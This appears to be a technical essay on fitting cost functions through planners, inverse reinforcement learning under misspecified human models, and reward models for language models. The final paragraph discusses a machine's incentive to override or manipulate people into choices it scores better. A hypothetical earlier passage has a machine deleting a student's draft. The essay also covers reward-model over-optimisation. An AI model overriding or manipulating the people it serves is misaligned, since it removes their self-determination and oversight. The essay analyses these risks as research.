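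Chen and colleagues' results support using both measurements. When their networks solved a Sudoku correctly, the descent usually ended at a low energy with a small slope. Wrong answers tended to have higher energies and larger slopes, but some were at false minima, where the slope was also small. Choosing the lowest-energy answer from several attempts was more reliable than choosing the one with the smallest slope. However, training included a term that rewarded convergence on correct answers and penalised it on wrong ones. Without this term, accuracy from a single attempt fell from 98.96% to 45.32%. An ordinary cost is fitted without such a term, so a small slope may be a less reliable sign.

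A useless cost can pass this check. For example, a cost that is zero everywhere has no slope and no gap. In the obstacle example, the exaggerated cost has its minimum at 1.15, close to the demonstrated 1.04, and the gap is only 0.07. The check would detect the small error in position but miss the fivefold error in the preference for the right. A large slope or gap can also result from suboptimal demonstrations or a poor fit.

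### Varying the planner during training

Amos and Yarats suggest using several starting points in training, or randomising the number of steps, to stop a cost from adapting to one descent path. They did not test either method. Both make the planner's errors differ from run to run, so it is harder for one cost to offset them.

In the one-number problem, varying the number of planner steps reduces this dependence when the loop fits the steepness a of the cost ½a(u − θ)² as well as the target θ. With exactly ten steps, many combinations of a and θ match the demonstration. When the number of steps varies among five, ten and twenty, only θ = 1 with a = 10 matches it every time.

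The target is now right, but the steepness is ten times its true value of 1. This makes no difference while this is the only term in the cost. But if an engineer later adds a penalty for roadworks, it will have only a tenth of the weight it should have relative to the original aim.

If a is fixed at 1, random step counts help much less, because the planner falls short whether it takes five, ten or twenty steps. The best compromise is θ = 1.42. Varying the starting point can work better. If half the runs start from 0 and half from 2, the ten-step planner stops below the target as often as above it, and the fitted θ is exactly 1. The plans still miss by 0.349 in each direction, so the engineer gets the right cost and can still see that the planner is poor.

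Fitting the cost through several complete planners at once extends the idea to planners that differ in horizon or algorithm. It has the same weakness, since planners that all err in the same direction will still bias the cost in the same way. Including one accurate planner reduces the bias but does not remove it, unless a single cost can suit all the planners or the accurate one gets most of the weight. Each added planner also increases training time. For costs fitted to demonstrations, this method is still only a proposal.

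Some experimental evidence supports random step sizes. Chen and colleagues drew a new number of steps and step size for each stretch of training, then used fixed values in testing. When they also fixed the step size in training, single-attempt accuracy on Sudoku fell from 98.96% to 97.59%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. With five attempts per puzzle, accuracy fell from 99.79% to 99.39%. These comparisons show that random step sizes improved performance at one test setting. Showing that they also make the energy more tolerant of a change in step size would require testing both models at several step sizes.

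The researchers also tried descending from two random starting points for each puzzle and training only on the better result. This raised single-attempt accuracy to 99.36%, and using three or four starting points did not raise it further. Extra starting points did not help on a set of mazes with far fewer training examples. They also slow training, and every update already requires second derivatives of the energy.

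*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), an earlier paper on similar models, treats randomisation as a later refinement. It recommends tuning the step size first, because it matters most, then the number of steps, which may be drawn from a range, and finally randomising the step size.

### Stronger solvers and corrections outside the cost

Using a stronger solver to fit the cost function leaves less error for the function to absorb, but it does not correct errors caused by a short planning horizon or a wrong model.

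The main drawback is the extra computation, which depends on the method used to differentiate through the planner. In *Theseus*, Pineda, Fan and colleagues (2022) measured this on a task that estimates an object's position from touch sensors. Unrolling stores every step, so its memory use grew from about 34 to 262 megabytes as the number of steps increased. Implicit differentiation, which uses only the equations that a finished solution satisfies, needed about 28 megabytes for any number of steps. Under both methods, the time to find the solution still grew with the number of steps.

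Implicit differentiation also gave the lowest error on validation data, and both methods did best with 20 steps. But Pineda and colleagues warn that this ranking probably depends on the application. The step size was 0.05, so if the problem were linear, 20 steps would still leave 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the distance to the solution. Implicit differentiation assumes an exact solver, and taking more steps does not guarantee a nearly exact one. The comparison also measured accuracy only with the solver used in training, so it doesn't show how well the learned cost function would work with a different solver.

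Another option is to compensate for a short search by learning a better starting plan. In a motion-planning example, Pineda and colleagues keep the cost fixed and train a network to propose the planner's first trajectory. The training loss combines the distance from an expert's trajectory with the planner's own cost after only two iterations, so the network learns to start the search close to a good plan. A better planner can run without the proposal, but it would still have to optimize a distorted cost. The same approach could help keep a cost learned in the same training loop from absorbing the planner's errors, but if the network proposed poor starting plans, the cost would again learn to compensate.

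A terminal cost is the natural way to correct for a short horizon. In the lane-change example, a terminal cost that accounts for the remaining saving of 8g beyond the two-step planner's horizon lets the loop recover the true lane-change cost of 3. This correction falls to zero when the horizon grows to ten steps.

This works only if independent evidence determines the terminal cost. If the loop fits the step cost and terminal cost together, a lane-change cost of 0.6 with no terminal cost reproduces the demonstrations just as well. The engineer could estimate the later saving from recordings of complete drives, or include situations where the saving ends early. The estimate also has to change with the traffic and the cost of each step. Jain and colleagues added their learned terminal cost to a known step cost, so they did not test whether a terminal cost prevents a fitted step cost from absorbing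 the planner's errors.

Restricting the learned cost to a few features makes it less able to compensate for the planner's errors, so more of those errors appear as mismatches between planned and demonstrated behavior. However, the restricted cost may omit something the demonstrator cared about, and even a single weight can absorb a planner's error.

### Training without following the optimiser's path

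*LEO* (Sodhi, Dexheimer and colleagues, 2021) trains a system that uses sensor readings to estimate where a robot or an object has been. The system's optimiser, iSAM2, is fast but not differentiable, so the training method never differentiates through it. Instead, the method treats the cost as an energy E and assumes that the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially as its energy rises. Each round of training has three steps.

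1. Run the optimiser on the current energy to find a solution.
2. Draw sample trajectories from a bell curve centred on that solution, with a width that depends on the curvature of the energy.
3. Change the parameters so that the energy falls at the recorded trajectory and rises at the samples.

The change in step 3 is proportional to

−[∂E/∂θ at the recording − average of ∂E/∂θ over the samples].

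The derivatives are with respect to the parameters only, so the number of steps that the optimiser took doesn't enter the formula.

Sodhi and colleagues compared LEO with unrolling on the curve-fitting problem from Amos and Yarats, y = x sin(x). They trained an energy with LEO, with unrolled gradient descent and with unrolled Gauss-Newton steps, starting each search from either y = 0 or the correct answer. All three methods reached a low training loss from both starts. LEO learned the same surface each time, with a single valley along the correct curve, but the unrolled methods learned different surfaces for the two starts. When the search started from y = 0, their surfaces had several minima, some away from the curve. When it started from the correct answer, the energy only had to keep the optimiser there.

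This comparison is the clearest evidence that a change of training method can make the fitted cost less dependent on the planner. However, it covers only one small problem, and it compares the shapes of the energy surfaces without testing how each energy performs under a different optimiser. In the main experiments, on simulated navigation and on a real robot pushing objects, LEO had lower errors than a recurrent neural network and searches that try many parameter values. Those experiments did not include unrolling or a change of optimiser.

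LEO still depends on where the optimiser stops. In the one-number problem, ∂E/∂θ is θ − u, so training ends when the average sample equals the demonstrated value of 1. If the optimiser converges, the samples centre on θ and training gives θ = 1. If it stops after ten steps, they centre on 0.651θ and training gives θ = 1.535, the same value that unrolling gives.

A local minimum causes the same problem. In the obstacle example, the search that starts at −0.5 draws all its samples on the left until θ has fallen to about −1.5, so LEO exaggerates the preference for the right as much as the ordinary loop does. Samples from both sides would avoid this, but a single bell curve around one solution rarely provides them. LEO therefore needs an optimiser that converges to the correct minimum. This is a weaker requirement than a fixed path, but it is not trivial to meet in traffic.

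The bell curve saves time. On the navigation task, a more faithful sampler took about a hundred times as long, and Sodhi and colleagues found that training converged similarly with both. They also had to tune a temperature that controls how widely the samples spread, which they describe as critical. Finn and colleagues fitted their robot's cost with the same kind of probability model, but a new controller still did badly on the pouring task.

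### How the remedies compare

Refitting the cost after every planner change works around the dependence but doesn't remove it. Each refitted cost is paired with the planner used to fit it, which is the diagonal of the crossed test, where the fit can be perfect. The engineer has to keep the demonstrations, fit the cost again and repeat every safety test after each change, and can't use one cost on several different machines. Refitting also fails if the fitting loop can't match the demonstrations with the new planner.

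A related option is to learn the horizon and the reward jointly, but this selects a pair that works well together, so the reward still depends on that horizon. The table compares the main remedies by what they can correct and whether anyone has tested them.

| Remedy | Planner error it addresses | Evidence so far | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step size | Early stopping | Chen and colleagues found higher puzzle accuracy at one test setting | More training choices, possible change in steepness |
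| Random step count | Early stopping | Proposed by Amos and Yarats; Chen and colleagues used it along with other changes | Same |
| Several starting points | Early stopping, local minima | Small gain on Sudoku, none on mazes | More searches per example |
| Stronger solver | Early stopping, sometimes local minima | Pineda and colleagues measured cost and accuracy with the training solver | Time and sometimes memory |
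| Separate terminal cost | Short horizon | Jain and colleagues tested it with a known step cost | Needs its own data |
| Restricted features | Errors the features cannot offset | No isolated test | May leave out real aims |
| Several planners at once | Errors that differ between planners | Proposed | Training time |
| LEO | Dependence on the optimiser's path | Same surface from two starts in one small problem | Sampling, and an optimiser that converges |
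| Refitting | Any error the cost can offset | Follows from a successful fit | A new fit and new tests each time |

### If the planner will not change

Some engineers would leave the dependence in place. If the cost will only ever run with its training planner, compensating for that planner's errors is a benefit, and removing the compensation can make the results worse. Wainwright made a similar argument for probabilistic models.

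Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) argue in *Planning as Descent* that training a model separately from its planner lets a powerful optimiser exploit the model's mistakes. Their system therefore uses the same planning procedure in training and in use. It learns an energy function over whole future trajectories and plans by gradient descent on it, normally in two steps. On a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, the system succeeded in 95% of attempts after learning from a narrow set of expert demonstrations, while the best of six other methods succeeded in 68%. With more varied but noisier data, it succeeded in 98% of attempts and the best other method in 99%.

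The 27-point lead is strong evidence that a system tied to one planning procedure can work well. It does not show how much the matching procedure contributed, because the other methods differ in many other ways and mostly learn a policy or a value function. The system also has some protection against dependence on a particular path. In training, each search starts from a random mixture of the recorded trajectory and noise, and the loss compares the plan with the recording after every step. The energy therefore has to improve good plans as well as bad ones, and it has to keep a plan in place if the plan matches the recording before the search ends.

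The argument for keeping the compensation depends on the planner staying the same. A planner with a time limit, such as the air-traffic planner of Tolstaya and colleagues, changes whenever it runs on a faster computer, even if nobody edits the code. An engineer who relies on compensation can avoid this by limiting the number of steps instead of the time, and by storing the planner's settings with the cost function.

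## What a fitted cost says about the demonstrator's preferences

Most of the examples so far have a demonstrator who always finds the best plan, so all the error comes from the engineer's planner. But people are limited planners too. A driver looks only some way ahead, considers a few manoeuvres and picks one that seems good enough. The fitted cost then depends on both the demonstrator's planner and the training planner, and a better training planner can move it further from what the demonstrator wants.

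### Two planners in one fit

In the one-number problem, the ten-step planner starts from 0 and returns 0.651θ instead of θ. Suppose the demonstrator plans the same way and has a true θ of 1. The demonstrator wants u to be 1 but stops early and chooses 0.651. An engineer who fits the cost through the same ten-step planner solves 0.651θ = 0.651 and gets the true value of 1. An engineer who fits it through an exact planner gets θ = 0.651, because an exact planner chooses 0.651 only if the minimum is there.

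The table gives the fitted θ for several training planners. The true value is 1 throughout.

| Training planner | Optimal demonstrator (chooses 1) | Ten-step demonstrator (chooses 0.651) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 2.44 | 1.59 |
| 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 20 steps | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Each of these fits matches its demonstration perfectly. The fitted θ is the fraction of the distance to the target that the demonstrator covers, divided by the fraction that the training planner covers. θ is therefore correct whenever the two fractions are equal, even if both planners are poor. A stronger training planner brings the fitted cost closer to the true one only if the demonstrator is close to optimal. With a ten-step demonstrator, replacing a ten-step training planner with an exact one raises the error in θ from zero to 0.349.

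With θ = 1, an exact test planner chooses 1, which is what the demonstrator wanted but failed to reach. With θ = 0.651, it repeats the demonstrator's shortfall. The second value is therefore perfect for copying the demonstrator but poor for giving them what they were aiming for.

The choice of 0.651 could come from someone who wants 0.651 and gets it, or from someone who wants 1 and stops early. Recording more goals cannot distinguish these cases, because the demonstrator covers the same fraction of the distance every time, but changing the demonstrator's planning can. Suppose the demonstrator chooses 0.878 when given twice as long to decide. If θ is the value the demonstrator wants and r is the fraction of the gap that remains after the usual time, the two choices are θ(1 − r) and θ(1 − r²), and their ratio is 1 + r. The observed ratio is 1.349, so r is 0.349 and θ is 1. The engineer can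 calculate this without knowing the number or size of the steps, but has to assume that the demonstrator starts from 0, closes the gap at a constant rate and wants the same thing on both occasions. Someone who came to want more after thinking longer could make the same two choices.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and must infer p and R from it. The observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so more data would not help.

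The impossibility argument uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the person's policy π. This planner turns every reward into π, so the person's behaviour rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

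A natural reply is that a planner that ignores its goal is a silly explanation, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short extra program turns any pair into π by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair that explains π can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

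- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible planner-reward pair from one in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program.

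These pairs all predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but a strong planner would act very differently under each reward. With a reward of zero everywhere, it would have no reason to prefer any action. With a reward of 1 for the person's actions, it would copy the person in a task that never ends, but might put off finishing a task that does end, like the car that never parks. The −1 reward would lead it to avoid whatever the person does, and the mirror-image reward would lead it to pursue what the person most wants to avoid.

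A real fitting loop can produce something quite close to the pair with the 1s. In that pair, the planner looks one step ahead and the reward stores the person's decisions, much as a one-step fit can store them in an action value or an advantage.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. They support the conjecture with the amount of detail in human biases, which a sensible pair has to contain. For example, in an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, between cultures and even with their own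 earlier judgements. Even if the conjecture is false and a sensible pair is close to the minimum complexity, simplicity would not single it out, because the absurd pairs are also close to the minimum.

People infer each other's aims with some success, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about which aims are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. An engineer would have to supply similar assumptions.

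Their appendix suggests also looking at how a decision is made. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. The call is consistent with both explanations. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it calls when the cards suggest good odds or when Bob's manner suggests bad ones. Even then, anyone reading the code would have to trust that its variables mean what their names suggest.

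### Learning the demonstrator's planner

An engineer who does not know how the demonstrator plans can try to learn the planner along with the reward. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two versions of this, each with a different extra assumption. In the first, they assumed that the engineer already knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, and learned the planner from those tasks. In the second, they assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They trained the planner to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to match the demonstrator.

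The learned planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the standard calculation of long-run value. It ran for ten rounds. The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with a positive or negative reward on seven squares. Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators. One was optimal, one looked only a short way ahead, two discounted the future in ways that make people give in to nearby temptations, and two misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. Each also had a noisy version that sometimes took worse actions at random. Every run used 8,000 recorded policies, and the version with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner. To score a learned reward, the researchers gave it to an optimal planner and measured the share of the available true reward that the planner earned.

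Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The learned rewards led to 89.5% of the maximum reward when some tasks had known rewards, and 86.4% when the network began as a copy of an optimal planner. When Shah and colleagues instead trained the network to represent an assumed demonstrator and left it unchanged, the result was 67.0% for an optimal demonstrator and 79.7% for a noisy one.

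They also replaced the network with an exact calculation. The table shows the results for the optimal demonstrator. The middle column is the share of the demonstrator's actions that each planner and its reward predicted correctly after the grid's walls had moved.

| Planner used in the fit | Actions predicted | True reward earned by an optimal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network, some rewards known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
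| Network, began as a copy of an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network, neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Every row uses the same demonstrator and test planner, so the difference between the exact planner and the networks comes from the fit. The true reward fell by about a tenth when an approximate planner replaced the exact one during fitting. A learned cost that compensated for the planner's errors would produce this drop, but the experiment does not distinguish compensation from other faults in training.

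The last row is a warning against judging a reward by its predictions. With neither assumption in place, the network predicted the demonstrator's actions better than any alternative, and its reward was almost worthless. The 2.6% was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the reward hardly depended on whom the network was watching. The network had probably learned to produce the actions by itself, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's pair with zero reward. The exact planner had the opposite result, with the best reward and the worst predictions. (Several actions are often equally good on these grids, which lowers all the prediction figures.)

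The exact planner did worse than the learned planners for some demonstrators. For the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, its reward earned only 8.7%, while both learned planners earned about 91%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from giving up exact planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. Their figures support this for all six demonstrators without noise. Over all twelve, however, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well below either learned planner, because it did very badly on several of the noisy ones. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every task, which real people may not do.

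### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a human planner will be exactly right, so it matters how fast the inferred preferences go wrong as the model does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this with two functions. One, g, is the real process that turns the demonstrator's true reward R\* into behaviour, and the other, f, is the engineer's model of that process. With unlimited data, the engineer finds a reward R for which

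f(R) = g(R\*).

In the one-number problem with a ten-step demonstrator and an exact training planner, g(θ) is 0.651θ and f(θ) is θ, so the fit returns 0.651. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in f are harmless, meaning that R always has the same optimal policies as R\*. They also use a stricter standard that requires R to rank all policies in the same order as R\*.

If the engineer assumes an optimal demonstrator, no error is harmless by either standard. A common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes every action possible but better actions exponentially more likely. By the looser standard, this model gives the right answer for any demonstrator who takes every action with some probability and takes the optimal ones most often. By the stricter standard, the engineer can be wrong only about how random the demonstrator is. None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount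 factor or a wrong model of the environment.

The Boltzmann model accounts for random slips but not for a planner's systematic errors. A ten-step demonstrator who also makes random slips would most often choose values around 0.651, although the optimal value is 1. A short-sighted driver would most often stay behind a slower car even when changing lanes is better.

These results require the optimal policies to match exactly, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to usually give similar ones. They also note that narrowing the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about nearly correct models, finding that very mild errors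 in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a bad case. For any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, a demonstrator could differ arbitrarily little from the engineer's model and still lead the engineer to infer a badly wrong reward. The demonstrator they construct is peculiarly attracted to exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

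Their positive result needs a condition on how behaviour responds to the reward parameters θ. The logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising θ has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

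where θ̃ is the inferred value, θ\* is the true one, and D is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the demonstrator's real choices and the model's, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The one-number problem shows how much error this guarantee allows. Suppose the ten-step demonstrator's choices scatter around 0.651θ with standard deviation σ, and the engineer's model has them scatter around θ with the same σ. The divergence at θ = 1 is 0.349²/(2σ²), or 0.061/σ², and the smaller of the two curvatures is 0.651²/σ², or 0.424/σ². The σ cancels in the bound on the squared error, which is 0.287, so θ̃ can be wrong by up to 0.54. With plenty of data the actual error is 0.349. The guarantee holds, but it ensures only that the error shrinks as the model improves, not that the error is small.

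The guarantee also does not cover a demonstrator whose local search switches from one side of an obstacle to the other at some value of θ, because a concave function cannot jump. The guarantee is better suited to planners that stop early than to planners that settle in the wrong minimum.

Hong and colleagues derive an upper bound on the divergence when the demonstrator is more short-sighted than the model assumes. The bound grows with the difference between the assumed and real discount factors, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.9, the bound is 900, more than four times the largest divergence possible with those rewards.

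Their experiments are more informative than this limit. They varied how short-sighted or overconfident a simulated demonstrator was in three small grid worlds, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly and less than proportionally. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, with demonstrators that had stopped training early. These demonstrators are a fairly close match for an optimiser that runs out of steps.

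They also recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this human policy into the engineer's model, the error fell steadily. However, an engineer rarely has such a policy. The unknown reward in each of these experiments was also a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad, which left few ways for a wrong reward to go unnoticed.

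The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single best reward and that behaviour responds smoothly to it. Skalse and Abate assume neither. Hong and colleagues also measure the error in the reward's parameters, not the quality of the resulting behaviour. They explain that some environments amplify a small disagreement between two rewards, so no general limit on performance is possible. A stronger test planner can have the same effect.

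An engineer can sometimes learn more about preferences from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one, if the engineer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so the choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the engineer can tell which one is larger.

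### Long-term plans that look like short-term wants

In a 2017 essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans point out that when the data cover only a short stretch of each person's behaviour, a step in a long-term plan can look like something the person wants for its own sake. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who works late for several nights to finish a paper. If a machine assumes that the student cares mainly about the near future, it may infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

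In his introduction to a republished version of the essay, Rohin Shah observes that the worry about short-term data would disappear if one had the person's entire policy. The entire policy would fill the gap in the data, but it would not correct an error in the planner. Suppose a student studies on ten evenings, at a cost of 1 each, for an exam worth 20. A training planner with a one-evening horizon includes the cost of studying but not the value of the exam, so it can match the student only if the fitted cost of studying is below zero. A complete record would show that the student stops studying after the exam, so the fit could limit the negative cost to evenings before the exam. A long-horizon planner using that fitted cost could then keep lowering its total cost by postponing the exam.

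### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a related problem with *reward models*, which are rewards fitted to people's comparisons of answers. The fitting doesn't run a planner, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a reward model's usefulness still depends on the language model that trains on it.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues also consider the variance of its scores over the answers that a particular language model is likely to give. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks three answers, scoring them 0.51, 0.50 and 0. For a language model that gives only the two better answers, equally often, the variance is 0.000025. For one that gives only the middle and worst answers, equally often, it is 0.0625,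 or 2,500 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum training time for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3. With everything else equal, this minimum is about 14 times as long for the first language model.

The first language model would learn much faster from a cruder reward model that gives the best answer 1 and the other two 0, even though those scores don't distinguish the middle answer from the worst. Razin and colleagues prove the more extreme result that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. Their proof applies to a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every answer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they also found that a substitute reward with higher variance than the true reward could give better results. The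 substitute serves the same purpose as the surrogate costs that Jain and colleagues designed for a short-sighted planner.

Low variance in a reward model mainly slows progress, so longer training helps, but longer training on an inaccurate reward model may help at first and do harm later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this effect, called over-optimisation, in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to reproduce its judgements. As they optimised harder against a small one, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

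### Three ways to read a fitted cost

An engineer can treat a fitted cost as a controller setting, like the gain on an amplifier. The setting is good if the planner that uses it behaves well, and it need not reflect anyone's wishes. Skalse and Abate describe imitation this way, as a use for which the learned reward need not match the demonstrator's intentions. Xu and colleagues' finding that a shorter horizon can fit better also concerns this use, because they scored behaviour. On this view, 1.535 is the correct setting for a ten-step planner with an optimal demonstrator, and 0.651 is correct for an exact planner that should imitate a ten-step demonstrator. A stronger optimiser is a new controller, so the engineer has no reason to expect the old setting to work before retesting or refitting it. This reading is therefore safe, but it gives up on a cost that can be reused with other planners.

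More ambitiously, an engineer can treat the fitted cost as evidence about preferences, given an assumption about how the demonstrator plans. A choice of 0.651 then implies that θ is 1 if the demonstrator stops after ten steps, and 0.651 if the demonstrator is exact. Before installing a stronger optimiser, the engineer can run it on the cost implied by each plausible assumption. If the demonstrator covers at least 65% of the distance, θ lies between about 0.65 and 1, and an exact planner will choose something in that range. All of the resulting plans are safe if there is an obstacle at 1.2, but some lead to a collision if it is at 0.9, in which case the engineer needs to know more about the demonstrator before changing the planner.

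This reading fails if the true account is not on the engineer's list. Data can shorten the list, as when Yao and colleagues used demonstrators with different horizons to rule out wrong discount factors. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, data alone cannot produce the list. The true account is easiest to include when the demonstrator is itself a known controller, as it was for the humanoid robot in *TurboMPC*.

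The strongest reading drops the condition and treats the fitted cost as the preference itself. This implies that a stronger optimiser is always better, because it achieves more of what the demonstrator wants. The one-number problem is a counterexample, since an exact planner with the fitted value of 1.535 ends up further from the demonstrator's aim than the ten-step planner does. The reading is justified only if three things are true, none of which is established by a good match with the demonstrations: the training planner errs in the same way as the demonstrator, the demonstrations narrow the cost down to the right one, and the cost is reliable in the places a stronger optimiser will explore.

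Even a correct cost can give a machine an incentive to override a person's choices. Suppose a person wants 1 but chooses 0.651. A machine using the correct cost scores better if it takes the decision away from the person or manipulates them into choosing 1. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this incentive exists whenever a person is less than fully rational and a machine has the power to override them. They add that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination, so a person's wish to make their own decisions, including bad ones, would have to be added to the cost separately.
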